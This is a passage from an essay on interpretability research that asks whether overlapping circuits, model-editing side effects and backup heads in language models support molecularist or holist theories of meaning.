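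The overlap also helps to predict which problems a model will solve. When a model made little use of its numeral circuit on a problem written in words, it almost always got the answer wrong. When it did use the circuit, it was more likely to be right, but it was still often wrong. De Varda and colleagues point out that a model can use the same neurons for two formats without doing the same computation, and they don't yet have a theory of why the overlap predicts accuracy.

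Circuits for two tasks may overlap simply because the prompts look alike. This can hardly explain the results for numerals and words, which have almost no tokens in common, but it is a concern for many other comparisons. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) therefore includes a control task in which the model reads the same arithmetical expressions but doesn't have to calculate anything. If the control and the real task had the same circuit, that circuit would probably have more to do with reading the expressions than with calculating their values.

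Researchers can also find components on one task and ablate them on another, rather than finding a circuit for each task and comparing the two. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) gave Pythia-410M, a small open model, long strings of the letters B and C. They selected eight heads through which the proportion of the letters influenced the model's preference for "yes" or "no", then ablated these heads on a task in ordinary English. In this task, the model read 16 reports on, for instance, whether an item was open or closed, and had to judge whether one state had more support than the other. Ablating the heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random sets of eight heads from the same layers.

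This design includes a baseline and shows directly that the heads matter to both tasks, but not that they matter in every variant. When Li and colleagues changed only the order of the letters, heads selected for one order sometimes reproduced the effect almost perfectly in another, and sometimes did worse than no intervention.

### Shared features

The model reuses the features for opposites as well as heads. These features are much more specific than a head, so their reuse is harder to attribute to the choice of unit. Reuse of heads alone could be explained that way, because a head is a fairly large component and copying is a very general job.

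A more recent study from Anthropic suggests that some representations are especially suited to reuse. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for concepts that a model is ready to put into words at a given point in a text. They argue that these form a small, privileged set that the model can draw on for reports and flexible reasoning, while much more processing happens automatically. "Privileged" here means widely available inside the model, and a representation could easily be privileged in that sense without being privileged in the molecularist's sense.

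A feature that is active in two tasks may contribute differently to each. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single *steering vector*, a list of numbers added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Added at four different strengths, it steered the model for four different tasks. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steered for a task of their own but, when added together, steered for a third, unrelated task. Because Hewitt trained the vectors to have these effects, they show what a model can do with a direction, not what it normally does. They are still a good reason to check a shared feature's effects in each task separately.

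### Neurons with one main job

All this might suggest that the parts of a language model each serve several tasks, which has long been the standard view of neurons. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) still assume that each neuron contributes to several features and that its contribution depends on the context. In the autumn of 2026, several researchers argued that neurons are much more orderly than this.

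In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimates that about 90% of neuron *poles* in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata treats each sign as a separate pole. About 7% of poles have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

According to Cammarata, many neurons that seem to mix unrelated things responded to one thing early in training and then expanded to related ones. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training could easily think its triggers were arbitrary.

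The 90% figure is preliminary, and Cammarata says that it depends on what one counts as a single thing and how many of a neuron's weaker activations one considers. A neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which could be counted as one job or three. In a news report on the essay, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that the field can explain less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models.

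Two later studies support the idea more firmly. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) traced what activates each neuron and what later parts of the model do with its output, then grouped these small circuits into *modes*. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest, although some had several unrelated ones. This method bears more directly on reuse than listing the texts that activate a neuron, because it looks at the neuron's role in the computation.

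In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that, in the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once about 1% of the time or less. This is consistent with earlier work by Arora and colleagues, who found that circuits of neurons can be as small as circuits of learned features.

### One job, many tasks

Evidence for single-purpose neurons needn't count against reuse, because a neuron with one purpose can serve several tasks. One of Shone and Dunlap's own examples, a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, raises the score of "John" in two tasks that have nothing else in common. It does so both when the text is about the author of the fourth Gospel and when it is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program.

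This is possible because a neuron adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). The context determines how strongly the neuron fires, and with which sign, but cannot change the vector. A neuron can therefore add multiples of the same vector in quite varied contexts. For example, an automatic description of when the "John" neuron fires doesn't mention the name.

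Mover heads are similar. They copy what they attend to, and because this job is so simple, the same heads can help with names, colours and capital cities. Merullo and colleagues likewise suggest that a fairly small number of general building blocks might explain much of what models do. So whether a component has one job is a separate question from whether it serves one task, and most of the late-2026 evidence bears only on the first.

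*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep on each token for its predictions to remain almost as good. In the largest of Google's open Gemma 3 models, it was 21.5%, or about 286,000 neurons per token. The average neuron in that model is therefore kept on roughly one token in five. Few subjects come up that often, so many neurons must either have very general functions or make useful contributions outside their main one. This makes it hard to believe that most neurons go unused until their one subject comes up, though it doesn't refute Cammarata's estimate, which inneratom-ai has yet to test.

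Even a neuron with a narrow subject can serve many tasks. A neuron for the Titanic could help a model say when the ship sank, name the film's director, or predict "boat" as the next word. These tasks involve different inferences, and we can't tell from the neuron's subject which of them, if any, are related to the meaning of "Titanic".

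## Whether shared components join inference clusters together

A critic of the cluster reading can argue that, because circuits overlap, the clusters must run together into one. No one seems to have published the argument in this form, but it is easy to state:

1. An inference cluster is bounded: it contains a few inferences, not the whole web.
2. On the cluster reading, a circuit marks out an inference cluster.
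3. Circuits for different behaviours share most of their parts.
4. Changing a shared part changes every behaviour that uses it.
5. So the clusters merge, and none of them is bounded.

If the argument works, the molecularist has to give up either bounded clusters or the cluster reading, and would presumably give up the cluster reading.

Premise 3 is exaggerated, since the 78% overlap came from two tasks that researchers chose for their similarity. But the critic may not need that much overlap, because a series of clusters is connected if each one shares a single component with the next.

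### Chains of overlapping clusters

Suppose there are three clusters, with numbers standing for inferences:

$$A = \{1,2,3\} \qquad B = \{3,4,5\} \qquad C = \{5,6,7\}$$

The clusters form a chain, since A shares inference 3 with B and B shares inference 5 with C, but each still has only three members. Changing inference 3 affects only A and B, and changing inference 5 affects only B and C. The other five inferences each affect one cluster, so no single change affects all three.

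To merge the clusters, the critic needs a further rule that a meaning which depends on one member of a cluster also depends on all the others. Under that rule A first grows to {1,2,3,4,5}, because it contains 3, and then to all seven, because it now contains 5. The rule makes dependence transitive, and the premises don't include that assumption. Heavy overlap doesn't help the critic either, because the name and colour circuits together contain only 32 of the model's 384 heads.

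Holists have a reason to accept transitivity for inferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that in the chain from "squirrel" to "Australia", changing one word's meaning changes the content of the inferences that make up the meanings of other words. The content of the inference from "squirrel" to "animal" depends partly on what "animal" means. So if "animal" changes its meaning because people infer different things about koalas, one of the inferences that make up the meaning of "squirrel" changes too.

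Molecularists face this problem too, whatever happens inside language models. If "kill" depends on "die", and "die" has its own cluster, then "kill" depends indirectly on that cluster. A molecularist can reply that such dependence may eventually end, and that it may run in only one direction, so "die" need not depend on "kill". Overlap is always mutual, so a diagram of overlapping circuits can't show whether there is any dependence or which way it runs.

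Components don't spread changes the way the contents of inferences do. When a researcher alters one head, the weights of other heads stay the same, although their inputs may change. Suppose altering component 4 changes the input to component 3, and this affects the behaviour that circuit A produces. Then component 4 helps to produce that behaviour, and a complete circuit for it would already include component 4. Such effects therefore give no reason to extend a complete circuit.

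Premise 4 is also weaker than it looks, because it is about behaviour and the conclusion is about meaning. The encyclopedia distinguishes a change in what determines a word's meaning from a change in the meaning itself. Different determinants might produce the same meaning, just as different sets of exam marks can produce the same average. If a researcher ablates a shared head and the model still scores "Mary" above "John", but by a smaller margin, its behaviour has changed, but it isn't obvious that any meaning has.

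Even if circuits have no natural boundary because researchers choose the cut-off, it doesn't follow that a circuit might as well include the whole model. Block calls a similar argument about inferences fallacious. There is no principled line between bald men and men who aren't bald, but we don't conclude that everyone is bald. Molecularists still need a way to choose which inferences belong to a meaning, and a cut-off at the top 2% of heads doesn't give them one.

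### Heads that work like rules

The argument also assumes that any shared component could be part of a meaning. Mover heads copy whatever they attend to, which makes them more like a rule of inference than a premise. A premise such as "whatever is killed dies" is about particular concepts, whereas the rule that takes us from "if it rained, the grass is wet" and "it rained" to "the grass is wet" works for any two sentences. People use this rule to reason about both killing and sugar, but that doesn't give "kill" and "sugar" a common part of their meaning. The rule might, however, belong to the cluster for "if".

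Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, found a mechanism that comes close to such a rule. They gave GPT-2 Medium, the model in which Merullo and colleagues compared names and colours, syllogisms made of letters, such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". Some early heads raise the score of the wrong answer, B, because B followed "All A are" the first time. Induction heads detect that B occurs twice, another head uses this to lower B's score, and mover heads carry information about the terms to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts C. One important head has the same label, 19.1, as the negative mover head in the name task.

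The letters were arbitrary, so the circuit can't have relied on the terms' meanings. Kim and colleagues then replaced the letters with words, as in "All men are humans. All humans are mortal." The circuit was still necessary, but other heads, which carry knowledge of the world, also contributed. They conclude that the mechanism transfers between subjects but isn't purely abstract logic.

Other heads seem to respond only to patterns. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes that some early heads discard the tokens' identities and keep only the relations between them, for example that the first and third of three words are the same. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) identified three heads that behave this way. Their outputs were very similar for sequences with the same pattern, even when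 the tokens differed.

Neuroscientists call a similar pattern *neural reuse*. The cognitive scientist Michael Anderson argued in 2010 that brain regions routinely contribute to many kinds of task. This counts against the view that each region has its own task, such as reading or arithmetic, but each region could still perform one local operation that many tasks need. Brain scans also don't show how complete the sharing is, because each point in a scan covers very many neurons, and two tasks that activate the same point might use different ones.

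### Where the content is

The comparison with rules keeps clusters from merging, but it creates a problem for the cluster reading. If a head belongs to a circuit because it will copy anything, it can't be used to identify which inferences belong to a word's meaning, or where a cluster ends. Leaving out such content-neutral heads doesn't help much, since the few heads that serve only the name task or only the colour task aren't specific to any one concept either. A defender of the cluster reading has to look for the boundary in something finer, such as features or the input that a head receives.

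In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) show what the second option might look like. They gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model lists of items, each followed by an instruction such as "find the fruit". A small set of attention heads in the middle layers attends to the item that fits. Largely the same heads do this for different categories, and their queries encode the category.

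To test this, the researchers saved the queries from a prompt about fruit and inserted them into a prompt that asked for a vehicle in a different list. If the queries carry the category, the model should now choose the fruit in the new list. Across this and other types of object, the model chose as predicted in 86.3% of cases. The same heads also worked for people's professions (83.6%), and less reliably for the countries of landmarks (57.6%) and people's nationalities (50.4%). They failed almost completely for rhymes (4.1%), so they handle what words mean but not how they sound. These results come from prompts that put the question after the list.

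This is encouraging for a molecularist, because moving from "apple" to "fruit" is plausibly an inference that belongs to a meaning. But the inference is split between the query, which carries the test for being a fruit, and the vectors at the word "apple", which carry the information that an apple passes it. Neither is a component, so a list of components would leave out the part of the mechanism that distinguishes fruit from vehicles.

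Moving to features doesn't completely separate rules from content either. Researchers usually find features by training a separate network called a *sparse autoencoder*. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), some of these features correspond to operations and others to subjects. Williams and colleagues point out that the number of features also depends on the experimenter's choices. A small autoencoder may find one feature where a larger one finds several, so whether two concepts share a feature can depend on the autoencoder's size.

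### What would show that clusters had merged

Even if a feature carries content and several concepts share it, as "king", "queen" and "throne" might share a feature for royalty, this is only overlap, which molecularism permits. The clusters would have merged if altering the feature to change one concept also changed a model's inferences about unrelated concepts. Researchers have to decide in advance which concepts count as unrelated, because otherwise a defender of molecularism could classify any affected concept as related.

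Studies of model editing come close to this test. Researchers usually edit a model for a practical reason, such as correcting an outdated fact or removing knowledge of a dangerous subject, and they check for side effects because an edit that damages everything else is useless.

Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, removed 18 subjects, including Harry Potter, the Second World War and cannabis, from two models. They broke the tokens' initial encodings, or embeddings, down into directions that small groups of tokens share, picked out the directions related to the subject, and subtracted them:

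$$\mathbf{e}_t \leftarrow \mathbf{e}_t - \delta \sum_{i \in F} Y_{i,t}\,\mathbf{z}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{e}_t$ is the embedding of token $t$, $F$ is the set of directions to remove, $\mathbf{z}_i$ is one of those directions, $Y_{i,t}$ is how much of it the token contains, and $\delta$ is the strength of the edit. In the fullest version of the method, they also removed related directions from the MLP layers. The table below shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on four-option questions. The last column counts only accuracy above the 25% that guessing would give.

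| Questions about | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Above-chance accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The removed subject | 84.4% | 29.1% | 93% |
| Similar subjects | 92.4% | 76.4% | 24% |
| General knowledge | 65.0% | 60.4% | 12% |

The damage falls off with distance from the subject, as we would expect if the clusters overlap but remain distinct. If they had merged completely, the three losses should have been about equal. The spillover was larger when the model wrote its own answers, with accuracy on similar subjects falling from 79.3% to 56.1%.

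Individual answers show the same mixture. After Suslik and colleagues removed Harry Potter from the smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, it could still say who Prince Harry is, but when they asked for the main character in Harry Potter, it responded with a request for more context. Removing Valentine's Day from Llama was less selective. The model still described the scent of a rose, but it defined "romance" as a style of music instead of an emotion, and it got stuck in a loop when asked to suggest a romantic film. Hardly any molecularist would include Valentine's Day in the meaning of "romantic".

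These figures probably make clusters look more separate than they are. Suslik and colleagues selected directions that were much more common in tokens specific to the subject than in tokens from ordinary text, and tuned the edit to preserve other knowledge. They therefore showed that some parts of a model can be removed without much damage elsewhere. They did not alter directions that unrelated subjects use about equally, which matter most to the critic.

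### Edits that spread

In other experiments the damage was much less local. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, trained a small two-layer model on an artificial world of 2,048 numbered entities arranged in three circles. Each entity had a randomly assigned place in each circle, so its neighbours in one could not be predicted from its neighbours in another. Nishi and colleagues then corrected one fact that the model had learned wrongly. The model's recall of facts fell by an average of 22 percentage points, both for the edited circle and for a circle that the edit was not supposed to affect.

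This is what merging would look like, since accuracy fell as much on unrelated facts as on related ones. Nishi and colleagues explain that the model arranges its internal vectors in rings that mirror the circles, and that an edit distorts these rings. False facts that moved an entity further around its circle caused more distortion and damage. Even on facts that the editing method tries to protect, accuracy fell by about 2 points when the entity moved one place and by about 75 when it moved four. In Llama 3 8B, inserting false facts about the order of the months also distorted a ring of months and lowered the model's score on a general reasoning test.

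The months themselves are no embarrassment for a molecularist, who can say that "January" and "February" belong to a small group of words that depend on one another. The drop in general reasoning is more awkward, because most reasoning has nothing to do with the calendar. But it may be a result of the editing method. Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, removed the same 11 concepts with several methods. One of them was MEMIT, which rewrites individual facts, and which Nishi and colleagues had used to edit the months. Another removed only features related to the concept. In Gemma 2 2B, the two were about equally good at removing the concepts:

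| Share of original accuracy kept | MEMIT | Feature removal |
|---|---|---|
| The removed concept | 16.1% | 14.3% |
| Similar subjects | 38% | 84.1% |
| General knowledge | 56.9% | 97.2% |

If the concepts themselves had merged, no method should have been able to remove one and leave the rest nearly intact. Much of the damage from MEMIT therefore comes from how it changes the model. Feature removal also lowered the model's general knowledge, more so when the removed concept had many features, but this damage may be unrelated to shared content. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think it probably comes from small errors that accumulate when they rebuild the model's weights from features.

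Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, edited facts in three models with five methods to study which other facts an edit disturbs. The side effects on another fact correlated with how similar the model's internal vectors for that fact and the edited fact had been before the edit, with rank correlations between 0.70 and 0.92. Facts with similar vectors were often about different people or places. In one group of 1,149 facts in GPT-J, 87.9% of the close pairs had different subjects.

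So edits can spread between facts that aren't connected by the definitions of their words. It is harder to say how often this happens, because Baser and colleagues chose pairs with side effects ranging from weak to strong. They also measured changes in the model's scores, which can shift a good deal before any answer changes, and they describe their evidence as correlational.

Two features need not share any content for one to disturb the other. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, gives a simple approximation. If a researcher adds a feature's direction $d_f$ to the residual stream with strength $\alpha$, a later feature $j$ changes by about

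$$\Delta u_j \approx \alpha\, g_j^{\top} d_f$$

where $g_j$ is the direction to which feature $j$ is most sensitive. The change is zero only if the two directions are at right angles. A model that represents more features than it has dimensions can't keep them all at right angles, so some unrelated features will interfere with one another. In GPT-2 small, Duan found that the best predictor of such side effects was how crowded the space around a feature's direction was, although other predictors did better in other models.

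Interference of this kind joins clusters causally without giving them a shared member. A molecularist can treat it as noise, just as a loud radio can disturb a conversation without becoming part of what anyone says. This reply is weaker if the interference is large in ordinary use, but the experiments measure it only after someone has altered the model.

### The version that survives

The original argument fails because sharing parts does not make dependence transitive, and many of the shared parts work like rules. It does show that a set of attention heads can't be an inference cluster, or identify one, when the heads would do the same job for any subject.

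For features that carry content, a narrower argument remains:

1. If two circuits mark out the clusters of unrelated expressions, it should be possible to change the inferences that fix one meaning without changing those that fix the other.
2. For some pairs of circuits this is impossible, because they share a content-carrying feature that no method can alter for one expression alone.
3. So those two circuits do not mark out separate clusters.

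Even here a molecularist could reply that one physical part can realise two distinct inferential roles. But the argument doesn't depend on how many parts the circuits share, and researchers could test its second premise. They would need to find a feature that contributes to inferences about two unrelated words, alter it only where the text concerns one of them, and test the inferences about both. The editing studies don't do this. Suslik and colleagues removed features that were mostly specific to one subject, and Nishi and colleagues and Baser and colleagues edited whole facts without isolating a shared feature.

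## Heads and layers that take over after an ablation

Removing part of a model shows what that part does only if the rest of the model doesn't compensate, and in the name circuit it compensates for most of the loss. This is a problem for defenders of the cluster reading, who rely on ablation to find where a circuit ends, because heads that the circuit normally uses can look unnecessary.

### The eight backup heads

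Wang and colleagues had found several heads for nearly every job in their circuit, so they wanted to check that they hadn't missed any name movers, the heads that copy "Mary" to the output. They ablated all three known name movers at once. The logit difference between "Mary" and "John" fell by only 5%, although one would expect the model to lose most of its preference for "Mary" without these heads.

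They then repeated the path patching on the ablated model and found that heads which had contributed little before now did the most to raise the score of "Mary". They kept the eight that had an effect above 2% and no other role in the circuit, a choice they describe as arbitrary, and called them backup name mover heads.

Only four of the eight heads behave like name movers in the intact model. Two of the others attend equally to both names and copy both. One attends more to the first "John" and copies it, and one seems to copy the subject of the clause, which here is the second "John".

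Two of the eight backup heads, 9.0 and 9.7, can't have changed their output in response to the ablation. The first number in a head's label is its layer, and heads in the same layer run in parallel. The name movers are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, which are in the same layer as these two backups or a later one, so ablating them can't affect what the two backups compute. The backups' measured effect on the logits could still grow, because path patching lets a head's signal pass through later MLP layers and a final rescaling step, both of which may respond to the ablation. Ahmad and colleagues left these two heads out of their test of the circuit because the intervention couldn't affect them.

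The negative name movers changed as well. They normally lower the score of "Mary", but after the ablation they lowered the logit difference less, and one of them began to raise it. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, provide figures that show how much this kind of change matters. They used a single sentence template and zero ablation, and measured how much each group of heads added directly to the logit difference:

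| | Name movers intact | Name movers ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backup heads | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Logit difference of the whole model | 2.57 | 2.29 |

(The rows for the heads don't add up exactly to the last row, because other parts of the model also contribute.)

The name movers have a direct effect of 2.52 but a total effect of only 0.28, because other heads compensate when the name movers are ablated. The eight backups provide 1.11, about half of the compensation. The other 133 heads provide 1.17 by going from opposing the right answer to supporting it. Much of that 1.17 may come from the negative name movers. When Ahmad and colleagues altered the output of two name movers, one of the negative name movers responded about seven times as strongly as any backup.

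Ablating the three name movers together lowers the logit difference by 0.28, and ablating the eight backups together lowers it by 0.30. Ablating all eleven heads lowers it by 1.30, almost twice the sum of their individual effects (0.67). Without these eleven heads, the model still has about half of its original preference for "Mary".

### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues didn't know whether compensation happened outside their one task and model. They suggested it came from *dropout*, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to rely too heavily on any one part.

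McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found compensation in a much larger model, a 7-billion-parameter member of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and ablated each of its attention and MLP layers in turn. The effect is named after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

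They first measured each layer's direct and total effects on the logit of the model's preferred answer, ablating a layer by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because an ablation may also disrupt later layers. Outside the last layers, the two measures were only weakly correlated.

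To find out why, McGrath and colleagues compared the direct effects of the later layers before and after each ablation:

1. Run the model on a prompt and record the direct effect of every attention and MLP layer.
2. Ablate one layer and record the direct effects again.
3. For each later layer, subtract the first figure from the second, and add up the differences.

In symbols, the compensation for ablating layer $k$ is

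$$C_k = \sum_{l \text{ after } k}\left(D_l^{\text{ablated}} - D_l^{\text{intact}}\right)$$

where $D_l$ is the direct effect of a later layer $l$. If the ablated layer had a direct effect of $D_k$, the logit falls by roughly $D_k - C_k$. At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, it restored about 70% of the loss. A layer that normally added 2 to the logit would then have a total effect of only about 0.6.

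Few attention layers responded to an ablation. In one example, McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 increased its contribution while the other attention layers hardly changed. Many of the later MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the model's preferred answer, lowered it less after the ablation.

Compensation was most predictable when layer 23 of the model's 32 was ablated. The layer's direct contribution on a given prompt accounted for 92% of the variation in how much later layers compensated for its loss. Almost all of this compensation came from MLP layers that lowered the answer's score less than they did before the ablation, so the figure is not evidence of one attention layer taking over from another. Attention layers played a much larger part when the ablated layer was earlier in the model.

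DeepMind trained the model without dropout or any similar technique, so dropout can't be necessary for self-repair, although it may still contribute in GPT-2.

McGrath and colleagues worked with whole layers, so their results don't show which heads took over or whether the same ones did so on every prompt. They also tracked only the logit of the preferred answer. A layer may supply other information that later layers need, and they note that further experiments are needed to show whether the model replaces that too. This gap is important for a molecularist because two routes to the word "baseball" might involve the same inference or quite different ones, and the logit doesn't show which.

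### Why a backup can look irrelevant

Ablating each head by itself isn't enough to find backup heads systematically, because ablating a backup has little effect while the main heads still work. Gong and colleagues therefore measure each head's ablation effect twice, once with the main heads in place and once without them, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. They call this conditional co-ablation.

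Let $S$ be the set of main heads, such as the three name movers, and let $u$ be the head that the researcher is testing. Write $z_0$ for the intact model's logits and $z_M$ for its logits after she ablates a set of heads $M$. The two effects of ablating $u$ are

$$\delta z_u = z_0 - z_{\{u\}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \delta z_{u|S} = z_S - z_{S\cup\{u\}}$$

and the head's score is

$$\text{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(\delta z_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta z_u)$$

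Here $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change in the logits. It is the variance of the change across all possible next tokens, weighted by the intact model's probability for each token and averaged over the prompts. A change that raises every logit equally counts as zero because it doesn't affect the model's probabilities. The researcher has to specify the main heads but doesn't need to know the right answer to any prompt.

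A head scores above zero if it matters more after the main heads are ablated, and zero if it matters equally before and after.

Gong and colleagues also prove that some measurements of the intact model can't distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from a part that does nothing. Their proof constructs a simple example, in which the logits are

$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \left[q + (1-q)\,a\right]w$$

Here $w$ is the change in the logits that favours the right answer, and $z_{\text{base}}$ is everything else. The value of $q$ is 1 if the main heads are present and 0 if they are not. The backup's activation, $a$, is normally 1, and ablating the backup sets it to 0. An irrelevant part also has an activation of 1, but it doesn't appear in the equation at all. The bracket, which determines how much of $w$ the model receives, has these values:

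| | No further ablation | Backup ablated | Irrelevant part ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main heads present | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Main heads ablated | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the first row, ablating the backup has the same effect as ablating the irrelevant part. Their gradients, which measure how the logits would respond to a very small change in a part's activation, are also the same when $q$ is 1. The backup's gradient is $(1-q)w$, which is then zero, and the irrelevant part's gradient is always zero. Both parts also have the same activation, so any score that a researcher calculates from these three measurements will be the same for both. To distinguish them, she needs the second row, which she can only get by ablating the main heads.

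The proof shows only that such a case is possible. The backups in GPT-2 small aren't fully dormant, since together they add 0.57 to the logit difference in the intact model. The proof also doesn't cover other kinds of measurement, such as where a head attends. The known backups put an average of 19% of their attention from the last word of the sentence on the right name, compared with 3% for other heads. A researcher can identify the backups very well from this pattern alone, without ablation, but she has to know what name movers do in order to look for it.

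The backups in GPT-2 small respond more gradually than the word "dormant" suggests. When Gong and colleagues reduced the name movers' output in four equal steps, the size of the backups' output grew in four nearly equal steps, ending 15% above normal. This fits Ahmad and colleagues' argument that most of the heads respond in proportion to the change, through a connection already active in the intact model.

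The two studies disagree about some heads. Gong and colleagues give head 10.6 as their example of a dormant backup, because its direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21 when they ablated the name movers. Ahmad and colleagues could not detect a response in this head or in another backup, 10.1. The two teams altered the name movers and measured the heads' contributions in different ways, so both results may be right, but the disagreement is a reason not to treat the list of eight as settled.

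### How well the method finds backups

Gong and colleagues tested whether their method could distinguish the eight known backups from the 133 other heads that aren't name movers. They report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head. Guessing would give 0.5.

| How they ranked the heads | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of ablating each head in the intact model | 0.603 |
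| Best attribution method that uses only the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of ablating each head after the name movers are gone | 0.758 |
| Growth in the effect (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |

The third row shows why the subtraction is useful. Some heads matter a lot after the ablation simply because they already did before it. Still, the top of the ranking is more mixed than an AUC of 0.941 suggests. Only four of the top eight heads are known backups, as are six of the top twenty.

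Wang and colleagues identified the backups by ablating the name movers, which gives an advantage to any method that does the same. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second list without ablating the name movers. It contains five heads that attend to the right name and would copy it, but contribute little in the intact model. Three of them are among the original eight. Conditional co-ablation found the five heads with an AUC of 0.983, while ablating heads one at a time did slightly worse than guessing.

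They also checked that the heads' response preserves the model's behaviour. After ablating the name movers, they held sets of eight heads at their normal outputs so that these heads couldn't respond. Holding the known backups fixed lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, and holding the method's top eight fixed lowered it by 0.90. Holding random sets of eight fixed lowered it by 0.27 on average, with considerable variation.

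Eight heads that tend to be active with the name movers gave a much bigger loss, 1.97, although only three of them are known backups. This confirms that much of the compensation passes through heads that are not on the original list, but a large loss isn't enough to identify the backups.

The new heads also make the circuit a better description of the model. A complete circuit should respond to an ablation as the full model does. Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers in both the circuit and the full model, and measured incompleteness as the difference between the two responses. For a circuit without backups, the difference was 0.47. Adding the method's top eight heads reduced it to 0.24, while adding eight random heads left it at about 0.50. Wang and colleagues' circuit, which already includes their backups, had a difference of 0.30.

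One weakness of this measure is that a circuit can match the model's response to one ablation without containing the heads that produce that response. Eight heads that simply had large effects after the ablation reduced the difference even further, to 0.18, although only one of them is a known backup.

### Whether any damage would do

Gong and colleagues tested whether the backups respond to damage in general or specifically to the loss of the name movers. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those most similar to the name movers in how much their removal lowered the logit difference, how much it changed the model's output overall, and how deep in the model they were. They then ran the method with each of the 16 best matches in place of the name movers. The average AUC was 0.40, slightly worse than guessing, so the same eight heads do not become more important whenever the model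 is disturbed to a similar degree.

Other heads in the name circuit are a stricter comparison because they contribute to the same task. When Gong and colleagues removed the S-inhibition heads instead, the AUC was 0.69, and when they removed the induction heads, it was 0.36. The intermediate result for the S-inhibition heads is not surprising, since these heads direct the name movers' attention and may well affect the backups too. Removing just one of the three name movers gave an AUC of 0.94.

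Rescaling inside the model doesn't explain these results. When Gong and colleagues held the rescaling factors at their normal values, the AUC rose to 0.983.

*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) provides similar evidence from an image model. It compares ablating a block of the network with disturbances of the same size in the same place that are unrelated to what the block computes. How much the rest of the network compensates depends on the content that the ablation removes, not on the size of the disturbance.

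Because the backups respond to the loss of particular heads, a researcher can at least say which circuit they back up. This is better for the cluster reading than if any head could replace any other, since there would then be little point in drawing a boundary around a circuit. But the experiments identify the backups by their effect on the output, and four of the eight didn't favour the right name before the ablation, so their specific response is not enough to show that they carry out the same inference as the heads they replace.

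### How common compensation is

The list of known backups covers only one task in one small model. To test their method elsewhere, Gong and colleagues needed a measure of repair that didn't depend on such a list. They ablated a group of heads, held each remaining head in turn at its normal output, and recorded how much worse the model performed. The drop in performance shows how much of the repair depends on that head's response to the ablation.

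The comparison covered twelve cases, with three forms of prompt for each of four groups of heads from the name circuit. The scores and the measured repair were positively correlated in 11 of the 12, but the average correlation was only 0.12. The method therefore weakly predicts repair in other mechanisms, and its performance on the known backups is probably not typical.

They also tried the method on eight models from outside the GPT-2 family, with 160 million to 8 billion parameters. In each model they ablated the four strongest induction heads, then used the method to choose ten more heads to ablate. They measured how much ablating these ten reduced the model's ability to continue a repeated sequence of random tokens. It reduced this ability more than ablating ten random heads did in all eight models, and nearly three times as much in Llama 3.1 8B.

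Doing more damage than randomly chosen heads is a fairly easy test to pass, because most heads have little to do with repeated sequences. When Gong and colleagues used the next ten induction heads as the comparison instead, their method, conditional co-ablation, did more damage in only five of the eight models. The best attribution method applied to the intact model did slightly more damage on average than conditional co-ablation. These results show that further heads support the same behaviour in many models, but not that those heads were dormant or that only an ablation could have revealed them.

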